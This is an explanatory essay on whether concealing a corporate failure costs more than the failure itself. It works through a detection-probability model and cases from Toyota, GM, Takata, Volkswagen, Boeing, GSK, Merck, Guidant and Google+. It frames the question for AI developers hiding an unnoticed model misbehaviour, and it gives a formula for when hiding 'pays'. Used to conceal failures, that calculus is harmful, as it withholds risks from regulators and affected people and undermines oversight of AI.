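# Why hiding an accident is often punished more harshly than the accident, and what this means for AI developers

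## What is being compared when a cover-up is said to cost more than the accident?

When a product, a plant or a piece of software fails, the firm behind it usually finds out before anyone outside does. It then has to decide what to tell regulators, investors, courts and the people it harmed. If it lies, leaves things out or delays, and the truth emerges, it has to answer for the deception as well as the failure. Commentators on corporate scandals often claim that the deception costs the firm more than the failure, and so advise firms to own up. AI developers face the same decision when one of their models misbehaves and nobody outside has noticed.

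The Mary Ferrell Foundation, which runs an archive of American political documents, traces the saying "It's not the crime, it's the cover-up" to Watergate, the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters. Sussman recounts in *The Great Cover-Up* that on 21 March 1973 the White House lawyer John Dean tried to explain to President Nixon that the cover-up had become more dangerous to him than the crime.

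Burglary, though, is a poor model for an industrial accident. A burglary is always a crime, and many accidents break no law at all.

### Failure, violation and concealment

The underlying failure is the accident, defect, breach or model misbehaviour itself, apart from what anyone says about it afterwards. It may or may not involve a legal violation. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model legal rules, defines misconduct in *Criminal, Civil, and Administrative Enforcement Against Individuals and Companies for Organizational Misconduct* (2022) as breaking a criminal or civil statute, a regulation or a mandatory internal rule. A boiler maker can follow every standard, test its valves properly and still sell a boiler whose valve cracks. It may owe the injured customer compensation, but it has broken no rule for which it could be fined. A maker that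 skips a compulsory inspection, however, has broken the law even if every valve holds.

If the accident broke no law, the cover-up is the only offence to punish, so it will draw the larger fine even if that fine is small.

Concealment means knowingly lying about, leaving out, destroying or delaying information that a regulator, court, investor or victim has a right to. The plainest form is a false statement, as when the boiler maker tells its regulator that a valve passed a test it failed. Shredding the test report is almost as plain. Omissions are less plain, and American securities law treats some differently from others. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court interpreted a rule against misleading investors. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the rule covers half-truths, which are statements that are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. It does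 not cover pure omissions, where the company says nothing on the subject.

Other laws do punish failure to report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) lists several American examples. A firm that fails to report a release of hazardous substances risks fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. Firms also face penalties for failing to report violations of product safety statutes. The most familiar example is the hit-and-run driver, who generally commits a crime by failing to report the accident, even if the accident was nobody's fault.

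Delay is an omission that the firm eventually corrects. It can do as much damage as a lie if people keep using the product in the meantime, and the firm can lose the credit that an earlier report would have earned. The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which American federal prosecutors follow, treats a disclosure as voluntary only if the firm makes it promptly and before exposure or an investigation is imminent. The firm must also have had no existing duty to disclose, so a report that a regulation already required does not count as voluntary, however quickly the firm makes it.

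The weakest form of concealment is choosing not to look. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the American Law Institute counts it as knowledge if the person was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who cancels a test because she expects the valve to fail it meets both conditions. If she runs too few tests because it never occurred to her that the valve might crack, she may be negligent, but she is not concealing anything.

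### The kinds of cost

The word "cost" covers very different kinds of payment. A criminal fine punishes an offence. A civil penalty also punishes, but an agency or a court can impose it without a criminal conviction. Disgorgement and forfeiture take away what the firm gained from the misconduct. Compensation goes to the people who lost something, through a private settlement, an award of damages or restitution (a court order to repay the victims of a crime). In some private lawsuits, a court can add punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

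The consequences go beyond fines and lawsuits. A convicted firm may lose its licence or be barred from selling to government agencies (debarment). Its market value may also fall. That fall already reflects the fines and lawsuits investors expect, so adding it to the fines counts some of the money twice. Individuals can lose their jobs or go to prison. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors that a deal with a company should not protect anyone who works there, except in extraordinary circumstances or under a few approved policies.

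Fines are often roughly the cost of the lie, and compensation the cost of the accident. But if the boiler maker's lie kept a dangerous valve on sale for two more years, the people hurt in those years are victims of the lie as much as of the crack, and a settlement that pays all the victims from one fund will not show how much of the compensation is due to the lie.

### Deferred prosecution agreements

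Many of the largest American cases end in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge against the firm and then suspend the case. In return, the firm typically admits the facts, pays a penalty, gives up its gains, cooperates with the investigation and reforms itself, sometimes under an outside monitor. If the firm keeps to the terms, prosecutors drop the charge at the end and it has no conviction. If it breaks them, prosecutors can resume the case. A judge must approve the agreement but, as the American Law Institute notes, has only limited grounds under federal law to reject it.

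Prosecutors use these agreements because convicting a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as employees, pensioners and customers. The Justice Department calls the agreements a "middle ground" between declining to prosecute a company and convicting it.

The total announced in a corporate settlement can mislead because it may combine a criminal penalty with compensation for victims. *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025), a memo to the Justice Department's Criminal Division, explains why the two are combined. A court may order restitution only after a conviction, which a deferred prosecution agreement is designed to avoid. Prosecutors who want victims to receive money must therefore find another route, and one is to write direct compensation into the agreement. Boeing's settlement of more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX, for example, included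 a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. The rest was compensation for airlines and the families of the dead, so anyone who quotes the total as the fine overstates the fine about tenfold.

Totals from different authorities can also overlap. Galeotti's memo sets out when prosecutors may credit a payment to another agency against what the firm owes them. Adding up the amounts that several agencies announce can therefore give a total higher than the firm paid.

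### Two comparisons that can disagree

Suppose the figures are clean. There are still two different things someone might mean by saying that the cover-up cost more.

The claim can refer to two similar-sounding comparisons, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The same-case comparison sets what a single firm paid for concealing a failure against what it paid for the failure itself. The hidden-versus-disclosed comparison sets the total a firm pays if it hides a failure and the truth comes out against what it would have paid if it had reported the same failure.

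Tarn Boilers, an invented firm, discovers in January that a valve in its boilers cracks. It tells the regulator that the valve is sound, and the regulator learns the truth two years later, after many people have been hurt. Tarn pays $100 million for the recall and compensation, plus a $20 million fine for the lie. A same-case comparison puts the cost of the cover-up at a fifth of the cost of the accident. But if Tarn had reported the crack in January, it would have recalled the boilers before most of the injuries happened, and the total cost would have been $40 million. Hiding the crack therefore tripled the total, and $60 million of the extra $80 million was for recall and compensation, which the same-case comparison counts as part of the accident.

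In another version of the example, Tarn's boilers have a different valve. It also cracks, but the leak is almost harmless and compensation comes to $10 million. The regulator, angry at the lie, fines Tarn $50 million. By the same-case comparison, the cover-up cost five times as much as the accident, which would make a good newspaper story. But if Tarn had reported the fault in January, it would have had to stop sales and refit every boiler, at a cost of $90 million. Two years later it had replaced the model anyway. Even after being caught, Tarn paid $60 million in total, $30 million less than reporting would have cost.

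| | Paid for concealment | Paid for the failure | Total after discovery | Cost of reporting in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous valve | $20m | $100m | $120m | $40m |
| Nearly harmless valve | $50m | $10m | $60m | $90m |

Only the comparison between hiding an accident and disclosing it is relevant to incentives. When Tarn's managers meet in January, the valve has already cracked, and they can only choose whether to report it or hide it. They therefore need the figures in the last two columns, not the ratio between the first two.

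Unfortunately, nobody can look up the last column, which is what the firm would have paid if it had reported the accident. An analyst has to estimate it from similar firms that did report or from the terms that the authorities publish in advance. Same-case figures are easy to collect because settlements record what a firm paid, and they are good evidence of how severely courts and agencies treat lying.

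American prosecutors now publish such terms for nearly all corporate crime. Under a policy announced in March 2026 (*Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*), the Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The company must still give up its gains and pay restitution, as Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) points out. If it cooperates fully but its report does not qualify as voluntary, it can expect an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the guideline range. These terms do not cover customers' lawsuits or lost sales, which may make up most of the total cost.

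### When hiding pays

Both comparisons, as told so far, assume that the truth comes out. In January Tarn's managers do not know whether it will.

Kaplow and Shavell, two economists at Harvard Law School, put the decision in its simplest form. In their model a person who has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction *r* for certain. If he keeps quiet, the authority examines him with probability *p*, and if it does he pays a larger sanction *s*. He reports only if *r* is no greater than *p* times *s*. Put in terms of a firm, with all its costs counted and not just the fine, hiding pays when

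detection probability × cost of being found out < cost of reporting.

For the dangerous valve, discovery costs Tarn $120 million and reporting costs $40 million. If the chance of detection is one in four, hiding costs $30 million on average, which is $10 million less than reporting. If the chance is one in two, hiding costs $60 million on average, and reporting is cheaper. The break-even chance of detection is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of discovery, here one third. Below that, hiding saves Tarn money on average, even though discovery costs three times as much as reporting. With the nearly harmless valve, hiding is cheaper even if discovery is certain.

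The chance of detection depends heavily on the type of failure. The American Law Institute contrasts a large oil spill, whose existence and source are often obvious, with fraud, bribery and price-fixing, which tend to look like lawful business from outside. Even after a visible accident, a firm can still hide the cause or how long it had known about it, and the risk then is that an old email or a former employee will expose it. That risk accumulates over time. If Tarn runs a 5% risk of exposure each year, the risk over ten years is about 40%, which is above the break-even point. A manager who looks only at next year will greatly underestimate the risk the firm is taking.

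Costs that a firm bears whether it reports or is caught push it towards hiding. Suppose Tarn sells mainly to public housing authorities and would lose $100 million of business if it were guilty of an offence, whether it confessed or the regulator caught it. Reporting now costs $140 million and discovery $220 million. The gap is still $80 million, but the break-even probability rises from 33% to 64%. The American Law Institute likewise warns that reducing fines is not enough to bring firms forward if a guilty plea also means debarment.

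Aversion to risk, however, makes reporting more attractive. Kaplow and Shavell begin with people who care only about the average outcome, then allow for those who would rather pay a known sum than gamble. If a $120 million bill would bankrupt Tarn, its board might well prefer a certain $40 million to a one-in-four chance of ruin, even though silence would cost less on average, at $30 million.

The consequences for the managers who decide whether to report can also differ from those for the company. A manager who approved the valve may lose her job on the day Tarn reports the accident, but if Tarn hides it, it may not be discovered until after she has retired, if at all. The American Law Institute similarly expects small firms run by their owners to report less often, because the owners are often implicated themselves and a report that helps the firm could put them in legal jeopardy.

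## What did concealment cost carmakers and Boeing?

Some of the largest American settlements over hidden product dangers involve Toyota, General Motors, the airbag maker Takata and Boeing. Volkswagen's diesel settlement is usually listed with them, although nothing in its cars broke. Federal prosecutors accused all five companies of fraud rather than of building something dangerous. In the United States, a carmaker that unknowingly sells a defective car breaks the law only if it learns of the defect and then fails to report it and recall the cars. Even the fines that Toyota, General Motors and Takata paid to the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), were therefore for telling it too little or too late. The failures themselves cost the companies only repairs and compensation.

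### Toyota

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control in San Diego and crashed, killing a family of four. A dealer had fitted the wrong floor mat, which trapped the accelerator at full throttle. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, also had a separate problem with some accelerator pedals. A plastic part could make them stick when partly pressed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* describes what prosecutors said the company knew about both problems.

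Toyota had been hiding the mat problem since 2007, when NHTSA was investigating the same Lexus model. Toyota's own inquiry found that the design of several models made it easier for a mat to trap the pedal. Toyota kept the findings to itself, denied that any vehicle needed a recall and agreed to recall only 55,000 mats. Employees celebrated, and one wrote that Toyota would have faced "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs" if NHTSA had pushed for a recall of the pedal assembly.

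Toyota hid the sticking pedals for a shorter time but more deliberately. It received reports of them from Europe in 2008 and had the part changed there in spring 2009. By September 2009 it had reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car, and on 5 October it ordered the same change for the American market. On 21 October, during Toyota's talks with NHTSA about the mats, managers cancelled the order so that NHTSA would not find out about the fault. They passed on the cancellation by word of mouth and told staff to write nothing down. In November Toyota told NHTSA about a few complaints, but not what it knew about the cause. Meanwhile it assured customers that a recall of eight models had dealt with the "root cause" of unintended acceleration.

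The San Diego crash led newspapers to accuse Toyota of hiding defects. Toyota finally recalled the cars with sticking pedals in early 2010, but it falsely told the public, NHTSA and Congress that it had discovered the problem in October 2009 and fixed it within 90 days. Prosecutors spent four years investigating whether the company had been honest about its safety problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. announces $1.2-billion Toyota settlement* (2014).

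The case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014). In it, Toyota admitted that it had misled American consumers, accepted one charge of wire fraud and agreed to pay $1.2 billion, none of it tax-deductible. NHTSA had already fined Toyota a little over $66 million, about one eighteenth as much. The failure itself led Toyota to set aside about $1.1 billion in December 2012 to settle a class action by owners who said their cars had lost value, along with some related claims. Toyota had earlier estimated the worldwide cost of repairs, also at about $1.1 billion.

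The message about the $100 million shows what someone at Toyota thought honesty would have cost in 2007. Toyota later paid $1.27 billion in penalties, so by this measure concealment would have saved money on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 8%. This estimate is rough. It leaves out the lawsuits and lost sales that an early recall might have brought. Also, $1.2 billion of the penalties was for statements made in 2009 and 2010, and Toyota could still have avoided that part by telling the truth after the San Diego crash.

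### General Motors

The ignition switch in several small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled 2.59 million cars. A Bloomberg report in PropertyCasualty360 (2015) linked the switch to at least 124 deaths, the same number for which GM's own compensation fund accepted claims. *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*, an Associated Press report on KROC News, put the number at 169 or more.

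How long GM hid the defect depends on what counts as knowing. The company admitted hiding it from NHTSA and the public from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The Associated Press put the period at nearly a decade, and PBS at more than a decade. GM's engineers had known for years that the switch turned too easily. But a GM-commissioned inquiry by the lawyer Anton Valukas found that they had long treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, because they did not realise that the airbags switched off too. On that account, much of the decade was negligence, and the concealment began only when people at GM understood the danger.

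A lawsuit against GM by the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, exposed the defect. An engineer working for them compared switches from different years and found that GM had improved the part without changing its part number, which made the old fault hard to trace.

In 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed for reporting a defect late. In September 2015 GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged no employees. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, paid $594.5 million for deaths and injuries. On the day of the agreement, GM announced that it would spend $575 million to settle most of the remaining civil suits. The $300 million of this that went to shareholders was a cost of concealment, because they said GM had misled them.

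On this split, GM paid about $1.24 billion for concealment and $870 million to people hurt by the switch and their families. Repair costs could close the $365 million gap. GM recorded $1.3 billion for recall repairs in the first quarter of 2014, but that covered about seven million vehicles with various defects. If the ignition switch accounted for more than 28% of that sum, the failure cost GM more than hiding it did.

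### Takata

Takata's airbags could inflate with too much force and throw metal shards into the car. Fortune's *Why Takata Could Benefit From Pleading Guilty In Air Bag Defect Investigation* (2017) reported at least 16 deaths worldwide by January 2017, and the toll has since grown. The Indiana Lawyer's *Takata to pay $1B, plead guilty in US air bag probe* reported that the recall, the largest in history, was expected to reach more than 100 million airbags.

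Takata deceived its customers, the carmakers, by sending them false test results. Prosecutors said this went on for more than a decade (Vogeler, 2017, *Takata to Pay $1 Billion in Air Bag Scandal*). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, senior executives learned of the falsified data years before the company first disciplined anyone for it, in 2015. The deception came to light after airbags ruptured in crashes, carmakers began recalls and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2014.

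In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the judge ordered it to pay what prosecutors called a criminal penalty of $1 billion. Only $25 million of this was a fine. Another $125 million was for injured people who had not yet settled with Takata, and $850 million was for carmakers, for the cost of replacing airbags. In 2015 Takata had also agreed to pay NHTSA $70 million, rising to $200 million if it broke the agreement.

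The fine was small because Takata could not afford a larger one. The judge could have imposed as much as $1.5 billion, according to WNYC's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme*, but thought a fine that large would probably put the company out of business and leave its victims unpaid. Takata filed for bankruptcy four months later anyway.

It is hard to say whether the $850 million was a cost of the failure or of the concealment. It paid for replacing defective parts, but the court awarded it to the carmakers as victims of fraud, who had relied on false test results when they bought those parts. If Takata had sent them the true results at the start, they would have bought far fewer of the inflators and had far fewer to replace.

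### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The software worked as its designers intended, and there was no crash or failed part.

Volkswagen hid this from environmental regulators and buyers for about a decade. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, measured the exhaust on real roads and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year before confessing in September 2015.

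Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2017 that the company had agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The Local put its other American commitments at $17.5 billion, much of it for buying back cars and compensating owners.

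These are by far the largest sums paid by any of the four car industry firms, but they are weak evidence that cover-ups are expensive, though commentators often cite them as proof. A same-case comparison needs a failure separate from the lie, and Volkswagen had none because deceiving the regulators was itself the violation. Volkswagen is also a poor case for comparing hiding with disclosing. Toyota could have reported its pedals and kept selling cars with better ones, whereas Volkswagen's honest alternative was to build a different engine or sell fewer diesels.

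Part of the case does resemble an ordinary cover-up. After the road tests, Volkswagen lied about a violation it had already committed, and the obstruction charge was for destroying documents, according to Daily Sabah's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to emissions scandal in US, pays $4.3B fines* (2017). But the $2.8 billion covered all three felonies together, so nobody can tell how much of it was for destroying documents.

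### Boeing

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs. In both, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a faulty sensor.

Boeing's concealment began before anyone had died. The company admitted the facts in its 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a plane is fit to fly, and another decides how much training its pilots need. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS would switch on only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline flights would not normally make. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including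 take-off and landing speeds. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group.

According to the admitted facts, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed the change in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Both men then knew that the training group had an outdated description, but they didn't correct it. A week later the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's report. The motive was money, since airlines would have had to pay for any simulator sessions the FAA demanded, which would have made the 737 MAX harder to sell. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million.

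The deception lasted until December 2018. The training group did not learn that MCAS had changed until after the Lion Air crash, when investigators began to suspect the software. Boeing frustrated the prosecutors' investigation for the first six months, and they gave it only partial credit for cooperating after that.

The $2.5 billion settlement of January 2021 included the $243.6 million penalty, $500 million for the families of the dead, and $1.77 billion for airlines that could not fly their planes. Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid the airlines. Levin (2021), in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*, reported that Boeing had already set aside the entire airline portion, so the settlement added only $743.6 million to its costs. The penalty equaled what Boeing had saved on simulator training. Prosecutors started from that gain, as the sentencing guidelines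 direct, and chose the bottom of the resulting range.

Boeing blamed two low-level employees for misleading the FAA, according to Fortune (2024). Prosecutors tried only the former chief technical pilot, and a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Boeing itself has admitted the deception and paid for it. In September 2022 it also paid the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety after the crashes.

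In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to build a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge at once instead of keeping it pending. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) doubled the total penalty to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, with credit for the half that Boeing had already paid. Boeing also agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million and to spend at least $455 million on its compliance, quality and safety programmes.

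O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, but believed he had no power to refuse it. The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit and lost in March 2026. The judges wrote in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing had to pay "$1.1 billion in fines". That figure must include the families' compensation and the spending on Boeing's own programmes, since the new fine was $243.6 million. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

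Compensation for the families is still growing. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) puts the two Justice Department funds for them at a combined $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Private lawsuits can bring a family far more. In August 2026, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger, a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

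All of these sums are small compared with the cost of the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that cost at about $18.6 billion, mainly from compensating airlines and building planes more slowly. The estimate excluded the families' lawsuits. Boeing's penalties for deceiving the FAA and investors total $687 million, less than 4% of that estimate.

Telling the FAA's training group about MCAS in 2016 might have cost Boeing about $243.6 million in simulator training. If disclosure would have prevented the crashes, concealment multiplied Boeing's costs more than seventyfold, and it was the more expensive choice on average if the chance of detection was above 1.3%.

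Whether honest disclosure would have prevented the crashes is disputed. The Fifth Circuit attributed both to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which suggests that disclosure and better training could have saved the planes. But the Ethiopian Airlines pilots, unlike the Lion Air crew, knew about the software and still could not control the plane. Simulator practice might have given them the skill to do so. If practice would not have helped, much of the $18.6 billion was the cost of a badly designed system, and Boeing would have paid it even if it had been candid about training.

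### Where the compensation belongs

In fines and forfeitures alone, concealment cost Toyota, GM, Takata and Boeing more than the failure did, because nobody fined them for the defect itself. The usual claim that a cover-up costs more than the failure mostly does not hold when the cost of the failure includes compensation and repairs. By that measure, the failure cost Toyota nearly twice as much as the concealment. The difference is far larger at Takata and Boeing, and only GM's figures are close.

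But counting all the compensation as a cost of the accident is also a choice, and for Boeing a doubtful one. In October 2022 Judge O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were victims of Boeing's conspiracy because the conspiracy had directly harmed them. If he was right, the families' $944.5 million was a cost of the lie, and so, arguably, was much of the grounding. Boeing's result would then reverse again, making concealment the larger cost. Takata's would too if the carmakers' $850 million counted as a cost of the false test results.

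The table lists all payments to owners, carmakers, airlines, injured people and bereaved families as costs of the failure, and GM's payment to its shareholders as a cost of concealment.

| Case | Paid for concealment | Paid for the failure | Verdict on fines alone | Verdict with compensation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | $1.27bn | About $2.2bn | Concealment cost more | Failure cost more |
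| General Motors | $1.24bn | $870m, plus repairs | Concealment cost more | Too close to call |
| Takata | $95m | $975m, plus other recall costs | Concealment cost more | Failure cost at least ten times as much |
| Volkswagen | $4.3bn for the cheating as a whole | No separate failure | No comparison possible | No comparison possible |
| Boeing | $687m | At least $18.6bn | Concealment cost more | Failure cost at least 27 times as much |

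## What did concealment cost drug, device and software firms?

At Toyota, Takata and Boeing, compensation and repairs cost more than the penalties for lying. With drugs, the cost of the harm is harder to separate from the cost of hiding it. A prescription drug can be worth taking despite a dangerous side effect, so injured patients in the United States usually sue the maker for failing to warn them, and part of their compensation is for the maker's silence. In software, the harm is often hard to identify. A bug can expose the data of half a million people without any known harm to them, and then nearly all of the firm's costs come from how it handled the news.

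### GlaxoSmithKline and Avandia

In 2012 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay federal and state authorities $3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in US history. Only about 8% of the money was for hiding safety data from the regulator, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

| What GSK paid for | Kind of case | Amount |
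|---|---|---|
| Leaving Avandia safety data out of reports | Criminal | $243m |
| Illegal promotion of Paxil and Wellbutrin | Criminal | $757m |
| Misleading claims about Avandia's safety | Civil | $657m |
| Illegal promotion of Paxil, Wellbutrin and other drugs, and kickbacks to doctors | Civil | $1,043m |
| False price reports | Civil | $300m |

Drug makers must keep sending safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after a medicine goes on sale, so that the FDA can spot dangers that the original trials missed. Between 2001 and 2007 GSK did not report data from several studies of its diabetes drug Avandia, including two it had undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. From 2007 the FDA added two "black box" warnings, its most serious kind, to Avandia's label, one about heart failure and one about heart attacks. GSK pleaded guilty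 to failing to report the data.

The $657 million concerned alleged conduct close to concealment. The government alleged that GSK told doctors Avandia was good for cholesterol without any well-controlled study showing this, and that it sponsored events suggesting the drug helped the heart, although the label warned that it could harm it. GSK did not admit these allegations. If they were true, deception about Avandia cost the company $900 million in all.

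GSK settled with patients separately, and mostly in confidence. According to press reports in 2010, it paid roughly $460 million to settle one batch of about 10,000 lawsuits. By those figures, the failure cost GSK at least $217 million more than the unreported data did. If the misleading claims to doctors also count as concealment, then concealment cost more than the failure, unless settlements with other patients came to at least another $440 million.

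Avandia may have been less dangerous than it first appeared. In 2013 the FDA lifted its main restrictions on the drug after a new review of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes medicines. GSK had still committed an offence by withholding data from the regulators responsible for judging the risk, and a firm can commit that offence even if its product is safe.

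### Merck and Vioxx

Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after evidence emerged that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. The company paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle around 50,000 lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *Merck Will Pay $950M to Settle Investigation*. In 2011 it agreed to pay the government $950 million.

About a third of the $950 million that Merck paid to settle the Vioxx investigation had nothing to do with concealment. That third was a criminal fine of $321.6 million for promoting Vioxx as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002. The FDA knew about the promotion by September 2001, when it sent Merck a warning letter, as the Justice Department noted. The other $628.4 million settled civil allegations about unapproved marketing and about misleading statements on heart safety,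 and no public breakdown shows how much was for each. Merck's general counsel said that the company had "acted responsibly and in good faith", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Merck & Co. to pay $950M to settle Vioxx probe*.

Some of the $4.85 billion that Merck paid to patients was probably a cost of concealment, but there is no way to know how much. If all of it was for the failure, concealment cost Merck at most $628 million, about an eighth as much. But many of the patients accused Merck of knowing about the heart risk and playing it down. If a prominent warning had been on the label from the start, doctors would have kept Vioxx away from many people with heart disease, and patients who took it anyway would have had much weaker claims. Merck never admitted hiding anything, and because it settled, no court decided the point for most of the 50,000.

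### Guidant

Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which shock a patient's heart back into rhythm when it starts to fail. In some models, the current could jump back into the device and short-circuit it when the patient needed the shock.

The government alleged that Guidant learned of this flaw in its Prizm 2 model in 2002. Guidant corrected the design that November but kept selling the old stock. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* says that in August 2003 the company told the FDA the design changes had no bearing on safety, when safety was the reason for them. A second line, the Renewal, had a similar fault. After a patient in Spain died in July 2004, Guidant sent doctors what it called a "Product Update" by overnight delivery. The government considered this a correction to a dangerous device, which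 the law required Guidant to report to the FDA within ten days, but Guidant did not report it.

Guidant's sales representatives were meanwhile telling doctors that "nothing was broken". The company had stopped shipping the defective Renewals from its factory because of the risk, but it let doctors keep implanting hundreds that had already left. According to the Justice Department's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million*, Guidant gave doctors and the FDA a full account only in May 2005, after a *New York Times* reporter contacted the company. Three patients had died by the time of the public safety warnings that June.

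Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, both for leaving information out of reports to the FDA. The judge rejected the first plea agreement. In 2011 he sentenced the company to a $254 million fine, a $42 million forfeiture and three years' probation with unannounced inspections of its records (Justice Department, *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*). Boston Scientific, which had bought Guidant in 2006, paid the fine and forfeiture. It also paid $16.75 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia for not telling the public about the risks (Medtech Insight, *Boston Scientific settles ICD suits*), which brings the cost of concealment to about $313 million.

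Patients received less. In November 2007 Boston Scientific agreed to pay up to $240 million for 8,550 claims, or about $28,000 each. So Guidant paid more for the concealment than for the failure, even when compensation is counted as a cost of the failure. That was not clearly true of GM, GSK or any of the others. But if the recall and the replacement devices cost Guidant more than about $73 million, the failure cost it more than the concealment. A further $30 million settled allegations that Guidant had knowingly sold defective devices for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. That sum could be counted as a cost of either the failure or the concealment.

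Hiding the flaw probably also cost Guidant more than reporting it would have. If Guidant had reported it honestly in November 2002, it would have lost its unsold stock and some sales to competitors, and would have had to recall the Prizms already in patients. It eventually had to hold the recall anyway, with more devices to cover and $313 million in penalties as well.

### Google+

Google+ was Google's attempt at a social network to rival Facebook. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug that had let outside app developers see profile details users had not made public, such as email addresses and occupations. It fixed the bug immediately and told nobody outside the company. Smith (2018) wrote in *Project Strobe*, Google's eventual public account, that the bug might have affected up to 500,000 accounts and that Google had found no sign of any developer noticing it or misusing the data. This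 is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks and the bug had been there since 2015.

Most of what is known about the silence comes from a complaint by shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The appeals judge Ikuta (2021) had to take the complaint as true at that stage of the case, *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Facebook was then in a scandal because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested its users' data. Around April, Google's legal and policy staff told senior executives in a memo that disclosing the bug would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and would almost certainly force the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to testify before Congress. Pichai allegedly approved a plan to say nothing. In its April and July quarterly reports, Alphabet assured investors that its risks had not materially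 changed. The *Wall Street Journal* published the story on 8 October, and Google announced the same day that it would close Google+ to consumers.

Users then sued over the exposure of their data and received $7.5 million (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Google Plus Profile Litigation*, 2021), or about $4 for each of the 1.8 million people who filed a claim, before legal costs. Shareholders sued because Alphabet had not told them about the bug. They received $350 million, about 47 times what Alphabet paid users over the bug itself, in a settlement the same court approved in 2024 (*Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*).

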